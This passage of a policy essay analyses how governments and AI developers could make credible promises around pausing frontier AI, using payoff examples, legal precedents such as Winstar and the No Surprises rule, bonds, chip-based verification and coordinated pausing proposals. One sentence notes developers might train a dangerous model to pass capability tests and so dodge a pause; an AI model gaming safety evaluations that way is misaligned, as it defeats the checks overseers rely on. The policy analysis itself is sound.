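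Any price above 20 and below 100 leads to the same decisions. But with a breach penalty of 25, a price of 30 fails because a government facing a grave danger breaks its promise and loses 25 instead of paying 30, which puts the developers back at −13. The government would pay 24, since that is less than the penalty.

A lower escape fee can make a bargain acceptable to the developers when the penalty is too weak to do so. Suppose the government can avoid a penalty of 15, which was too small to satisfy the developers, by paying them 14. It still pauses over both disputed and grave dangers, but the payment reduces the developers' loss from each pause to 16. Their expected payoff is −10 − 0.3 × 16 = −14.8, slightly better than −15, so they sign.

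| Terms of escape | When a second pause happens | Government would expect | Developers would expect | Do they sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government judges the danger | Always | 42.5 | −40 | No |
| Perfect judge | Grave danger | 35 | −13 | Yes |
| Judge who can't tell disputed from grave | Disputed or grave danger | 39 | −19 | No |
| Price of 14 paid to developers | Disputed or grave danger | 34.8 | −14.8 | Yes |
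| Price of 30 paid to developers | Grave danger | 32 | −10 | Yes |

A price of 30 covers the developers' whole loss, so they don't mind being paused and no longer gain 1.5 from safety research that halves the probability of a grave danger. At a price of 21 they would still lose 9 from a pause, so the research is worth 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 to them. This is a reason to set the price not much above 20, but that depends on knowing that 20 is the right number, which may be impossible.

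### Who sets the price and who collects it

The simplest method is to write a fixed payment to developers into the bargain. They then gain nothing by holding out for more or by building data centers they don't need. But a sum that seems generous at signing may be trivial after three years of rapid growth. The parties could tie the payment to something hard to inflate, such as the industry's audited revenue in the year before the pause, although a young company with large debts and few customers would get too little.

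The developers must also be able to collect any compensation they are owed. In the domestic version, this depends on what American courts would make the government pay. Between two countries, it depends on whether the country that owes the money wants to keep cooperating, and the evidence from trade is discouraging. Under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country could protect an industry that imports had seriously injured, but it had to compensate its partners or let them retaliate. Countries took such measures 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Helfer, summarizing research by Pelc, reports that compensation and retaliation came to play only a trivial role. Governments came to rely instead on conditions that a country had to meet and that others could challenge through adjudication.

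Instead of charging money, the agreement could require a country that demands a second pause to halt its own laboratories first, under inspection, and restart them last. A country that truly fears the danger would give up little, since it wants those laboratories to stop anyway, but a leading country that invented the danger to hold back its rival would lose part of its lead. This test of sincerity works less well on a country that is behind, which might gladly stop for a year if that also stopped the leader.

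The most serious objection is that any price discourages a government from pausing in an emergency. A government that thinks a new system might kill many people shouldn't be worrying about its budget. In the example, the price of 30 never prevents a pause that is worth more than it costs, because the government values a pause for a grave danger at 100. But real governments have other reasons to hesitate, and a president might wait for better evidence just to avoid defending the bill to voters.

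A fixed price doesn't make the government count a pause's benefits to people in other countries, but at least everybody knows how large the shortfall is. If the danger is disputed, other governments would have to contribute a little over 10.

Charging by the month would make the tax less harmful. If a year costs 30, a month costs 2.5. A government with an alarming but unclear report could buy two months for 5, have experts examine the system, and then decide whether to pay for the rest. It still wouldn't buy a month in calm times, when a month is worth only about 0.4 to it. The developers might object that stopping and restarting a training run costs more than the lost days, and could reasonably ask for a higher price for the first month.

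The government could also halt development first and pay the developers later, so that a budget dispute wouldn't delay the pause. But the developers would then be relying on another promise from a government that already had what it wanted. They would be safer if a third party held the money before the danger appeared.

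## Whether a government can bind its successors

If the US government broke a no-further-pause promise, developers could ask a court to let them keep training, but they would almost certainly lose. They could instead sue for money and might win, though perhaps only ten or fifteen years later.

### A law against its own repeal

The strongest promise would be a statute that forbids a second pause and forbids later Congresses from changing the statute. American courts would be very unlikely to enforce the second prohibition. The traditional reason, given by the English jurist William Blackstone in 1765, is that every Parliament has the same absolute authority, so none can limit the next.

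In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), Justice David Souter wrote that the rule against one legislature binding its successors has always been in some tension with the U.S. Constitution. In 1810, for example, the Supreme Court stopped Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had granted, partly because the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. That ban doesn't cover the federal government. Congress can still create some rights that later Congresses must respect, but Souter called the extent of this power "somewhat obscure."

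Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argued for dropping the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. In their example, a law bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority can repeal the ban. A simple majority could get around this by first repealing the two-thirds requirement and then the ban. But the drafters can prevent that by also requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal the requirement itself.

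A government that can bind its successors can credibly promise not to exploit someone after they cooperate, which is the assurance developers need. Lenders, for instance, might charge a government less interest if it could repudiate its debts only by a supermajority vote.

The main drawback of entrenching a law is that later legislators can't act on what they have learned since it passed. Posner and Vermeule reply that this drawback varies from case to case and has to be weighed against the benefits. Their reply is reasonable, but the drawback is about as serious as it can be with AI, because the reason for a second pause may be a danger nobody knew about when the law passed. So even people who accept their argument could refuse to entrench a promise not to pause again.

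Sterk (2003) objected that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce an entrenched law. Without court enforcement, developers would depend on later legislators to obey it. Posner and Vermeule's best example shows the risk. The Senate's rules require 60 votes to end most debates, and they protect this requirement against change by a simple majority. Later Senates had obeyed the requirement when the two wrote, but in 2013 and 2017 simple majorities exempted nominations from it by voting to reinterpret the rule.

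Congress could take the more modest step of including a clause in a pause promise that no later law overrides it unless that law refers to it and says so. The National Emergencies Act has a similar clause. A majority could still order a second pause, but not through a vague sentence in a spending bill.

Even an ordinary statute would give developers some protection, because it would bind the president until Congress changed it. Changing it takes both houses, usually 60 senators, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of each house. In the running example, Congress would replace the imperfect judge, and the developers would sign if Congress approved a pause for fewer than a third of disputed dangers. The statute would also have to restrict existing national security powers, such as those used to issue the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models.

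### The lottery that Mississippi sold

A company that pays a government for a promise does not necessarily get a stronger one. In February 1867, Mississippi's legislature gave a 25-year charter to the Mississippi Agricultural, Educational, and Manufacturing Aid Society, which ran a lottery. The society paid the state $5,000 at the start, then $1,000 a year plus half a percent of its ticket receipts.

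The next year, a convention drafted a new state constitution that banned lotteries, including those the state had already authorized. Voters ratified it in 1869. When the attorney general sued the operators in 1874, he admitted that they had complied with every term of their charter.

In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a lottery company even though the company had paid for its charter. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that a legislature cannot bargain away the police power, which is a state's power to protect matters such as public health and morals. Anyone who accepts a lottery charter gets only "a suspension of certain governmental rights in his favor, subject to withdrawal at will."

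Waite did allow states to sell some things, such as part of their power to tax, because taxation helps pay for government but is not itself governing. A promise about AI is not covered by this exception, because a state that can't sell the right to run a lottery can hardly sell the right to train a system that might kill people.

It is less clear whether the same limit applies to the federal government. The government's lawyers argued in *Winstar* that it did. Souter answered that this might be so but didn't matter, since nobody in that case was asking the Court to stop a new law.

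### What regulators promised the thrifts

*Winstar* grew out of the savings and loan crisis. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and lend the money as mortgages. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old fixed-rate mortgages earned, and about 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. The federal agency that insured the deposits did not have enough money to close them all, so regulators asked healthier thrifts and outside investors to take them over.

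Since the failing thrifts owed more than they owned, the regulators had to offer buyers something in return for taking them over. Glendale Federal, a profitable California thrift, had a net worth of $277 million in 1981. It took over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million, which should have left the combined business about $460 million short. The regulators let Glendale record the Florida thrift's shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over 40 years. (Goodwill normally means the value of a firm's reputation, loyal customers and the like.) On paper, Glendale then had enough capital to keep lending. Glendale's accountants estimated that the government avoided a loss of about $800 million.

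The Court considered this deal along with two others.

| Buyer | Year | What it took over | Time to write off the goodwill | After Congress changed the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glendale | 1981 | One Florida thrift | 40 years | Survived by raising private money |
| Winstar | 1984 | One Minnesota thrift | 35 years | Regulators seized its thrift |
| Statesman | 1988 | One Florida thrift and three in Iowa | 25 years | Regulators seized its thrift |

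In 1989, Congress required thrifts to hold capital worth at least 3% of their assets and stopped them from counting goodwill toward it, except for a shrinking allowance that ended by 1995. Congress had good reason to do this, because counting goodwill as capital had hidden how bad the thrift crisis was, and by one estimate the crisis eventually cost the public $140 billion. But the buyers of failed thrifts had already taken on those thrifts' debts and could not give them back.

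### Why they got money and not an exemption

The three buyers sued for damages for breach of contract. They did not ask to be excused from the new capital rules, and they accepted that the regulators could not have bound Congress.

Seven of the nine justices agreed that the government was liable. Souter, writing for four of them, read each deal as a kind of insurance. He used an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a former justice, in which someone promises that it will rain tomorrow. That person can't make it rain, but can agree to pay if it doesn't. Similarly, the regulators couldn't stop Congress from changing the law, but they could agree that the government would bear the loss if it did.

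On this reading, the deals took no power away from Congress. The new rules applied to Glendale as they did to everybody else, and paying it damages would not exempt it from them. Souter contrasted this with a broken promise of a tax exemption. Refunding the money would cancel the tax, so a court would order a refund only if the government had given up its power to tax in unmistakable terms.

Souter admitted that having to pay damages might discourage Congress from passing needed laws. But he thought the government would suffer more if nobody could trust its contracts, because everyone who dealt with it would charge more.

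Justice Antonin Scalia and two other justices reached the same result by different reasoning. They thought the insurance reading was novel, since nearly every contract makes someone liable for not performing. They required an unmistakable promise of the favorable treatment and found that the government had made one.

The government also argued that it should not have to pay for the effects of "public and general" laws. In an older case, a man who had bought silk from the army could not recover damages when the government's railroad agency held up the shipment, because the agency had acted for the public and not to escape the sale. Souter and two other justices replied that Congress had passed the 1989 law partly to get rid of deals like the ones in dispute. All four justices in his group added that the defense fails anyway if the contract assigns the risk of a new law.

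After winning on liability, the thrifts still had to fight to be paid. Murphy (2001), in *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*, counted 120 similar cases, with total claims of $20 billion to $30 billion. Five years after the ruling, 95 were still before the trial court. That court had awarded Glendale $909 million, but an appeals court threw out the award in 2001 because lost profits were too speculative. It told the trial court to work out what Glendale had spent in reliance on the promise. In August 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law and 23 years after the merger, the appeals court upheld an award of $381 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Loses Ruling in Challenge by S&L*.

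### A promise to pay for a second pause

After *Winstar*, AI developers would do better to ask the government to promise a set payment if it orders another pause than to ask it never to order one. A later government could disown a promise never to order another pause, as Mississippi did with its lottery's charter. An American court is much more likely to enforce the promise to pay, because it leaves the government free to act. Such a promise also states explicitly what Scalia would have wanted to see. It is, in effect, the priced exit described in the previous section.

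If the contract doesn't specify damages, a court will set them, and may set them too low. Suppose the government faces no other penalty and damages would cover the developers' whole loss of 30 from a second pause. The government then pauses again only for a grave danger, and the developers sign. But if damages shrink in the same proportion as Glendale's, from $909 million to $381 million, the developers get only about 12.6, and the government will pause over a disputed danger too. The developers then expect −10 − (0.3 × 17.4), or about −15.2, so they refuse to sign.

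An AI company might do worse than Glendale. Its main loss would be the profit from a model it never trained, which a court would probably find too speculative, as one did with a thrift's lost profits. The company could recover money it had spent on data centers in reliance on the promise if it showed that it would not have built them otherwise. The United States usually owes no interest for the years before a judgment unless the contract or a statute provides for it.

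The delay also weakens deterrence. A president who ordered a second pause in 2029 might leave the damages for the president in 2044 to pay. Damages paid that late may compensate the developers a little, but they won't make many officials hesitate.

A fixed sum would avoid most of these problems, but an agency could not offer it alone. The thrift regulators' authority was upheld because a 1978 law let them guarantee buyers against loss. Federal officials generally can't promise open-ended payments without Congress, so Congress would have to authorize the AI contracts and preferably set the money aside.

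### Moving the promise into a treaty

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which makes it harder to enact than a statute. It is no harder to override in domestic law, because when a treaty and a statute conflict, American courts apply the later one. Posner and Vermeule point out that overriding a treaty does not cancel the country's obligation to its treaty partner. China could therefore still accuse the United States of a breach, and retaliate, after an American court had dismissed the case.

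One American treaty promised a Native American people that nobody could change its terms without the consent of three-quarters of the adult men living on the land. Congress later broke the treaty, and in 1903 the Supreme Court refused to intervene, calling the matter a political question.

A treaty with China would also do little for American developers, who would not be parties to it. Many investment treaties let companies bring claims before arbitrators, but they protect foreign investors, so an American company usually can't use one against the US government.

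A developer in China would have less to rely on, although the written law is somewhat similar to *Winstar*. The Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 allows an agency to withdraw a valid license if the law or the circumstances change and the public interest requires it, but the agency must compensate the holder for property losses. A 2025 law on private business forbids local governments to break their promises to companies on the ground that officials have changed.

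Neither law would stop the national leadership. Chinese courts can't strike down national laws, and they answer to the Communist Party. In July 2021, the government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which wiped out most of a large industry, and investors had no realistic way to challenge the decision. Chinese courts would be even less useful to a foreign state, which would have to rely on inspections and its own ability to retaliate. Chinese leaders change less often than American ones, so there are fewer successors who might break a promise, but the leader who makes it can also drop it more easily.

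### "No Surprises" for landowners

The closest working precedent for the domestic bargain comes from the Endangered Species Act, which forbids people to "take" a listed animal. Taking includes killing the animal and can include destroying its habitat. Since 1982, landowners who want to log or build where such animals live have been able to get a permit if they agree to a habitat conservation plan. The plan might require them to leave part of the land alone or pay to restore habitat elsewhere.

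Few landowners were interested at first. According to the planning newsletter CP&DR, each plan had to include a clause that let federal agencies change its terms whenever they thought it necessary, so landowners saw little point in paying for one.

In August 1994, the Clinton administration announced a policy called "No Surprises". The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Habitat Conservation Plan Assurances ("No Surprises") Rule* (1998) made it a regulation. A landowner who keeps to a habitat conservation plan will not have to provide more land, water or money for the species the plan covers, or accept further restrictions on the use of land or water for them, even in unforeseen circumstances.

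The rule distinguishes foreseeable changes from unforeseen ones. The plan can specify in advance what the landowner will do about a foreseeable change, such as a fire in a dry forest. If it doesn't, the agencies can't demand more without the landowner's consent. For an unforeseen change, the agencies have to prove that it has occurred. They may then adjust how the landowner carries out the plan, for instance by moving effort from one protected area to another, but any extra land or money has to come from someone else, in practice the government or a charity. The rule sets no money aside for this, so an animal in trouble may have to wait for Congress to provide it.

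Despite the assurance, the agencies can revoke a permit if the landowner's activity would appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild and nobody has fixed the problem in time. They have called revocation on this ground a last resort, and the rule gives the landowner no right to compensation for it.

A pause promise could copy this structure by requiring the government to pay for any second pause except one ordered in response to a grave danger. In the running example, this would work as well as a perfect judge, but the weak point is again who decides whether a danger is grave. That is harder to judge than the number of birds, which a biologist can count, because there is no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to causing a disaster.

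Environmental groups led by the Spirit of the Sage Council challenged the assurance in court for years. They sued in 1996 because the government had adopted the policy without asking for public comment, and the settlement led to the formal rule. They sued again in 1998. Their main argument, as summarized by the Washington Legal Foundation (2004), was that the agencies were issuing permits that would fail to protect species when circumstances changed.

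In 2003, a federal court found that the agencies had added the revocation terms in 1999 without proper public comment. It sent both those terms and the "No Surprises" rule back to the agencies because the two were linked. For several months in 2004, the agencies could not issue new permits with the assurance. After taking comments, they republished the revocation terms in the Federal Register (2004) that December, and in 2007 the court upheld both rules. A government that wants developers to rely on an AI promise would do well to publicly settle the terms for ending the promise when making it.

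The assurance seems to have persuaded landowners. The government approved only 14 plans in the first ten years, but more than 200 were in place by late 1997. Some of this growth came from new listings of species and from an interior secretary who promoted the plans energetically. There is less evidence about how the animals fared. The economists Christian Langpap and Joe Kerkvliet found in 2012 that species with plans tended to be doing better than similar species without them. Their finding supports the plans, but it can't show whether the same plans would have done more good without the assurance, or whether landowners would have signed them.

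The precedent is smaller in scale than an AI pause. If one plan fails, the government can buy some land. A second AI pause would affect a whole industry at once and could cost the government far more than any agency's budget.

### The promise that fifty states did not make

A federal promise would leave the states free to order their own pauses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so a halt there could hurt them nearly as much as a national one. Developers would therefore want Congress to preempt (override) such state laws.

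Congress can't simply tell the states not to legislate. Under Supreme Court precedent, a federal law that blocks state laws must also regulate private actors (Fu and Phillips-Robins 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). A promise of no state pauses might meet this test if Congress wrote it as a right belonging to developers. The 1978 law that deregulated airlines works in roughly this way. It barred states from regulating fares and routes, which left airlines free to choose their own.

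In 2025, the House passed a measure broader than a ban on state pauses. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it.

Past deals suggest one reason it failed. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Congress usually replaces the state laws it overrides, and it tends to act when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. Carmakers opposed California's first limits on vehicle emissions in the 1960s. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own, the carmakers asked for national standards. Congress authorized them in 1965 and overrode state rules two years later, except in California.

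In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht proposed a trade of this kind between two camps in AI policy. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop quickly, would accept a narrow but strong federal law on the safety of frontier models. In return, safety advocates would accept a federal bar on state AI laws, covering more subjects than the safety law itself. Leicht thought that codifying SB-53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, would not be enough for safety advocates, who would need at least light testing of models before release or some regulation of the companies themselves.

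Leicht's case rests on a prediction that accelerationists and safety advocates are both about to lose influence. As voters start to care about AI, they will focus mostly on jobs and children, and politicians will write laws to match. Accelerationists will find it harder to resist regulation, but safety advocates won't get the regulation they want, because unions and child safety groups have no reason to use their influence on frontier risks. Meanwhile, the two camps would waste their money fighting each other. One new accelerationist campaign group had started with $100 million. Leicht wanted the camps to settle before the 2026 midterm elections, and to begin talks in private, since either side could lose allies if the talks became public and failed.

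Under this deal, unlike the pause bargain, neither side would have to concede first, because both would get their law on the same day. But the ban on state laws would be more durable than the safety testing. The ban needs no staff or budget, and companies can rely on it in court as soon as it takes effect. Testing needs experts and money every year, so a later administration could let it decline without repealing anything. Neither side can guarantee what the next Congress will do. Safety advocates who took the deal could end up with no state laws and a federal law that nobody enforced.

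The deal did not happen in time. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't override those laws by order alone. The voluntary accord he and the AI companies signed in September 2026 didn't override them either. When the midterms were held in November, there was still no general federal bar on state AI laws. That month, Amodei was still arguing for a federal frontier law that would let states go further in most areas, which is nearly the opposite of what Leicht had offered the industry.

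## Collateral, staged exchange and conditional pauses

Developers who can't rely on Congress or the courts could try to trade in small steps. For example, a homeowner who doesn't trust a builder can pay after each finished floor, so that neither ever owes the other much.

A pause can easily be split into stages. In the running example, the developers lose 10 from a one-year pause, or about 0.8 a month, and they could restart in any month if the government let them down. A promise never to pause again can't be split this way, because the government can't begin to keep it until the restart, and by then the developers have nothing left to give in return. The two sides could alternate a month of pause with five months of free development, but the developers wanted to escape repeated halts like these.

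The government therefore has to hand over something else while the pause lasts. It could offer:

- a bond, which is money that a third party holds and gives to the developers if a second pause comes
- licenses of fixed length, which let a developer train new models for, say, five years after the restart
- a compensation statute, in which Congress fixes the payment for a second pause in advance and spares developers the years of litigation that the thrifts went through

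The government can issue licenses in installments. A developer might earn six months of licensed training for each month of pause, so a one-year pause would earn a six-year license. To order a second pause, the government would have to revoke licenses it had already issued and give reasons that a court could examine. But a later Congress could still cancel the licenses or repeal the statute. A bond is harder to take back because the government no longer holds the money.

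### What a bond does in the example

Suppose the government posts a bond of 25, which goes to the developers if there is a second pause. The bond is the exit price of a withdrawal clause, paid before anyone knows whether the government will want to leave. Like a breach penalty of the same size, it deters a pause over a disputed danger, which is worth 20 to the government, but not one over a grave danger. The government again expects 32.5. The developers expected −13 under the penalty because nobody received it. With the bond, they expect −10 − 0.1 × (30 − 25) = −10.5, and they sign.

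The government would prefer a smaller bond. The developers will sign for anything above about 13.3, but a bond of that size would not stop the government from pausing over a disputed danger. If the government drafted the terms alone, it would probably offer just enough to get the developers to sign.

The government could also pay in monthly installments of about 2.1 during the pause. Each month of the pause is worth the same amount to the government, so it never loses by making the next payment. In the tenth month, the deposit would pass 20 and begin to deter a pause over a disputed danger.

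A bond covers only one pause, so once the developers have collected it, nothing deters a third pause unless the contract requires the government to refill the account. Like any payment to developers, the bond also makes safety research less valuable to them. With the bond, halving the chance of a grave danger is worth 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to them, down from 1.5. Whoever holds the money must also decide what counts as a pause.

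### Promises about using AI

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a harder promise. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would leave them alone even if it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning AI so powerful that it could impose its will on any rival indefinitely. If the United States seemed likely to build such AI, a rival that feared for its survival might attack first.

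Patell and Guest describe two obstacles that a pause promise faces. One, the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. In the running example, a bond of 25 fails if the value to the government of a pause over a disputed danger rises from 20 to more than 25. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. Developers would have little use for an artifact like the Declaration of Independence, so a deposit that grows with the industry's revenue seems more practical.

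The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, whether through an election or because power changes the people who hold it.

A state cannot prove its good intentions by paying a sunk cost, which it loses whatever it does later. A state that plans to attack has more to gain from being trusted than a peaceful state does, so it will pay too. Likewise, in the pause example, a government that never orders a second pause expects 25 from the bargain, while one that always orders a second pause and faces no penalty expects 42.5. The dishonest government would therefore pay any fee that the honest one would. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, have the same flaw because the state pays them whether or not it keeps its word.

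Tying hands means arranging to suffer a loss only if one breaks the promise. In Patell and Guest's model, this works if the loss is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage, which might be enormous. A pause promise requires a smaller loss, since the gain from pausing over a disputed danger is limited. But damage to a leader's reputation may not be even that large a loss. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and voters might well cheer one who broke a promise to AI companies.

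Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. The state pays these up front and recovers them by keeping its word, as with a bond. In their tying-hands model, a large enough penalty leads aggressive and restrained governments to make the same promise and keep it. The other side can therefore rely on the promise, even though it learns nothing about the government's intentions. For the same reason, a bond partly solves the type shift problem, because one president's deposit also deters the next from breaking the promise, unless the next one values a pause much less.

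The most extreme option, a foreclosure guarantee, makes breaking the promise impossible. It is too rigid for a promise not to pause again, but it suits the first pause because both sides want cheating to be impossible until the restart.

### Where to keep the money

Patell and Guest point out that if the government places a deposit in escrow with a third party and gets it back after five years, it can wait until then and break its promise without losing the deposit. They suggest depositing something that the government can leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and operate them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. For an international pause, a neutral country might hold chips from both sides and also check that nobody was using them for secret training.

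A country with a decisive advantage might take its deposit back by force. In the domestic version, Congress could pass a law reclaiming the money. Holding the deposit in a foreign bank would be safer, but Congress would probably never agree to that.

The penalty could also be automatic. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, sanctions would return after a set time unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. However, Russia and China refused to recognize them, so the procedure formally restored the sanctions without ensuring that every country would enforce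 them.

Deposits could also help enforce the first pause. Suppose that in Gan's game, a country caught cheating also loses a deposit worth 1, which leaves it with nothing. The required chance of catching a cheat in time then falls from 32% to 22%, and the required response window falls from 6.9 months to 4.4. The agreement would still hold in month 24, whereas without deposits it failed in month 18.9.

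### Limits built into chips

Hardware could make the first pause harder to break. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a security processor, attached to an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case, that could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and limit what it will do. During a pause, it might prove that the chip has taken no part in a forbidden training run and won't take part in one before a certain date. If the limit expired automatically on that date, the pause would end unless a government acted to prolong it, for example by forbidding training by law.

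Rival states would first have to trust the device. Each might fear that the other had hidden a back door in it. One solution is to include two security processors, one from each side, and have the chip lock itself if they disagree. This might raise the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored devices.

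A cheater would have to tamper with many chips to break a training pause but might need only one to steal a model, so the technology is relatively well suited to a pause. But the states would also need a register of chip factories, data centers and older chips that lack the device.

Such hardware would do much less for the no-further-pause promise, because a chip can't detect whether a regulator is delaying a license application. Its designers could require the developers' consent before a new limit takes effect, but the government could still cut off the power. The hardware would also make a second pause easier to carry out, so developers would need a larger bond.

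Timing is another problem. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop, which would be too late for a pause in the near future. It might be ready in time for a second pause, but the bargain doesn't allow one.

### Pausing when a test fails

The main alternative is to drop the promise and instead pause whenever there is good evidence of danger. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards, and must delay development if necessary until they are in place.

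Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that all frontier developers follow such a rule together:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
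4. The developer and outside experts investigate the failure and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The cycle repeats each time a model fails. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The proposal doesn't say how dangerous a capability must be or what makes two models similar, though it depends heavily on both.

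Developers could also lose more from these pauses than from the one in the one-time bargain. They would stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models they were already selling, so they would lose current revenue as well as future progress.

Developers could abuse the scheme by training a dangerous model to pass the tests and so avoid a pause. They could also trigger a pause dishonestly, either to hold back rivals if they were ahead or to catch up if they were behind.

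Alaga and Schuett compare four versions, in which developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. They expect little from voluntary pausing. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract, and a company that did sign might pay damages instead of stopping. They think the shared auditor is the best version for now, because it would test every developer in the same way and could see who kept training. Eventually they would like the law to require both tests and pauses.

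### May competitors agree to stop?

American antitrust law may forbid some of these versions. The Sherman Act bans conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A promise among rivals to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like one of these, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

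Voluntary pausing carries fairly little legal risk because it involves no agreement, while a contract among developers carries the most. A shared auditor would be easier to defend than a contract, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Felstead notes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating all help prove that an illegal agreement exists. The measures that make a pause credible may therefore also make it easier to prosecute.

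Safety may not be a good defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. A court might treat a catastrophic danger from AI differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages. Even if federal officials chose not to sue, state attorneys general could.

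Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Obeying a one-time pause ordered by Congress would not be a conspiracy either. An informal deal at the White House would probably give the companies less protection.

### Anthropic's revised promise

A company can avoid antitrust trouble by promising to stop on its own, but it can then revise the promise without anyone else's agreement. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

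The company argued that if one developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It had hoped its policy would encourage governments and rivals to adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly. It had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A few months later, in an essay Felstead quotes, the company's Anthropic Institute wrote that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. It added that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

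Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

The episode looks like time inconsistency, because Anthropic could have predicted in 2023 that its rivals would keep going. The company can answer that it has since learned that its rivals would not adopt the same commitment. But no outsider could hold Anthropic to the old policy, so developers' promises to stop can be as hard to believe as a government's promise not to stop them. A large deposit might have made Anthropic keep the commitment, or deterred it from making one.

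### Stopping first

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander started an argument about whether an AI company should stop before its rivals do. He opposed a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, as the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, people who think their AI company may destroy the world should stop working there at once and warn the media and governments.

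Alexander wanted to preserve an alternative in which the more careful companies race ahead, build dangerous AI first, and use their lead to make it safe before others catch up. Vitalik objected that people who openly want to dominate the world have essentially the same plan, since both groups race ahead believing they are the good guys.

They agreed on more than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, noted that Alexander still supported a global pause. In March, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had made fun of opponents who kept hearing "unilateral" when supporters proposed a pause that would also bind China. In a reply to Vitalik, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander's first choice was a pause by everyone, and his second was a pause among the companies most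 worried about alignment.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training and moves the staff to safety research and products. It decides for itself what counts as a pause, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. If its rivals don't pause too, it resumes training. This resembles Lifland's plan for an American pause to open talks with China.

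Such a pause makes a staged exchange possible. The company risks a few months of progress and sees how others respond before it risks more. The company also avoids most of the antitrust problem, at least until it starts discussing terms with its competitors.

Whether others will follow depends on what they would gain by racing ahead. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes independently, compares AI development to a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). He argues that it need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

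Suppose extinction is worth 0 to a country, a surviving world that it leads is worth 1, and one that its rival leads is worth v. If neither rushes, assume that a surviving world is worth the average of 1 and v. Against a patient rival, rushing is then worth 0.5, and waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 + v)/2

so the country should wait if v is above about 0.11. If a world led by its rival seems hardly better than extinction, it should rush, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush too. Irving's pause could move two worried rivals from racing to waiting, but it would only give a skeptical one time to get ahead.

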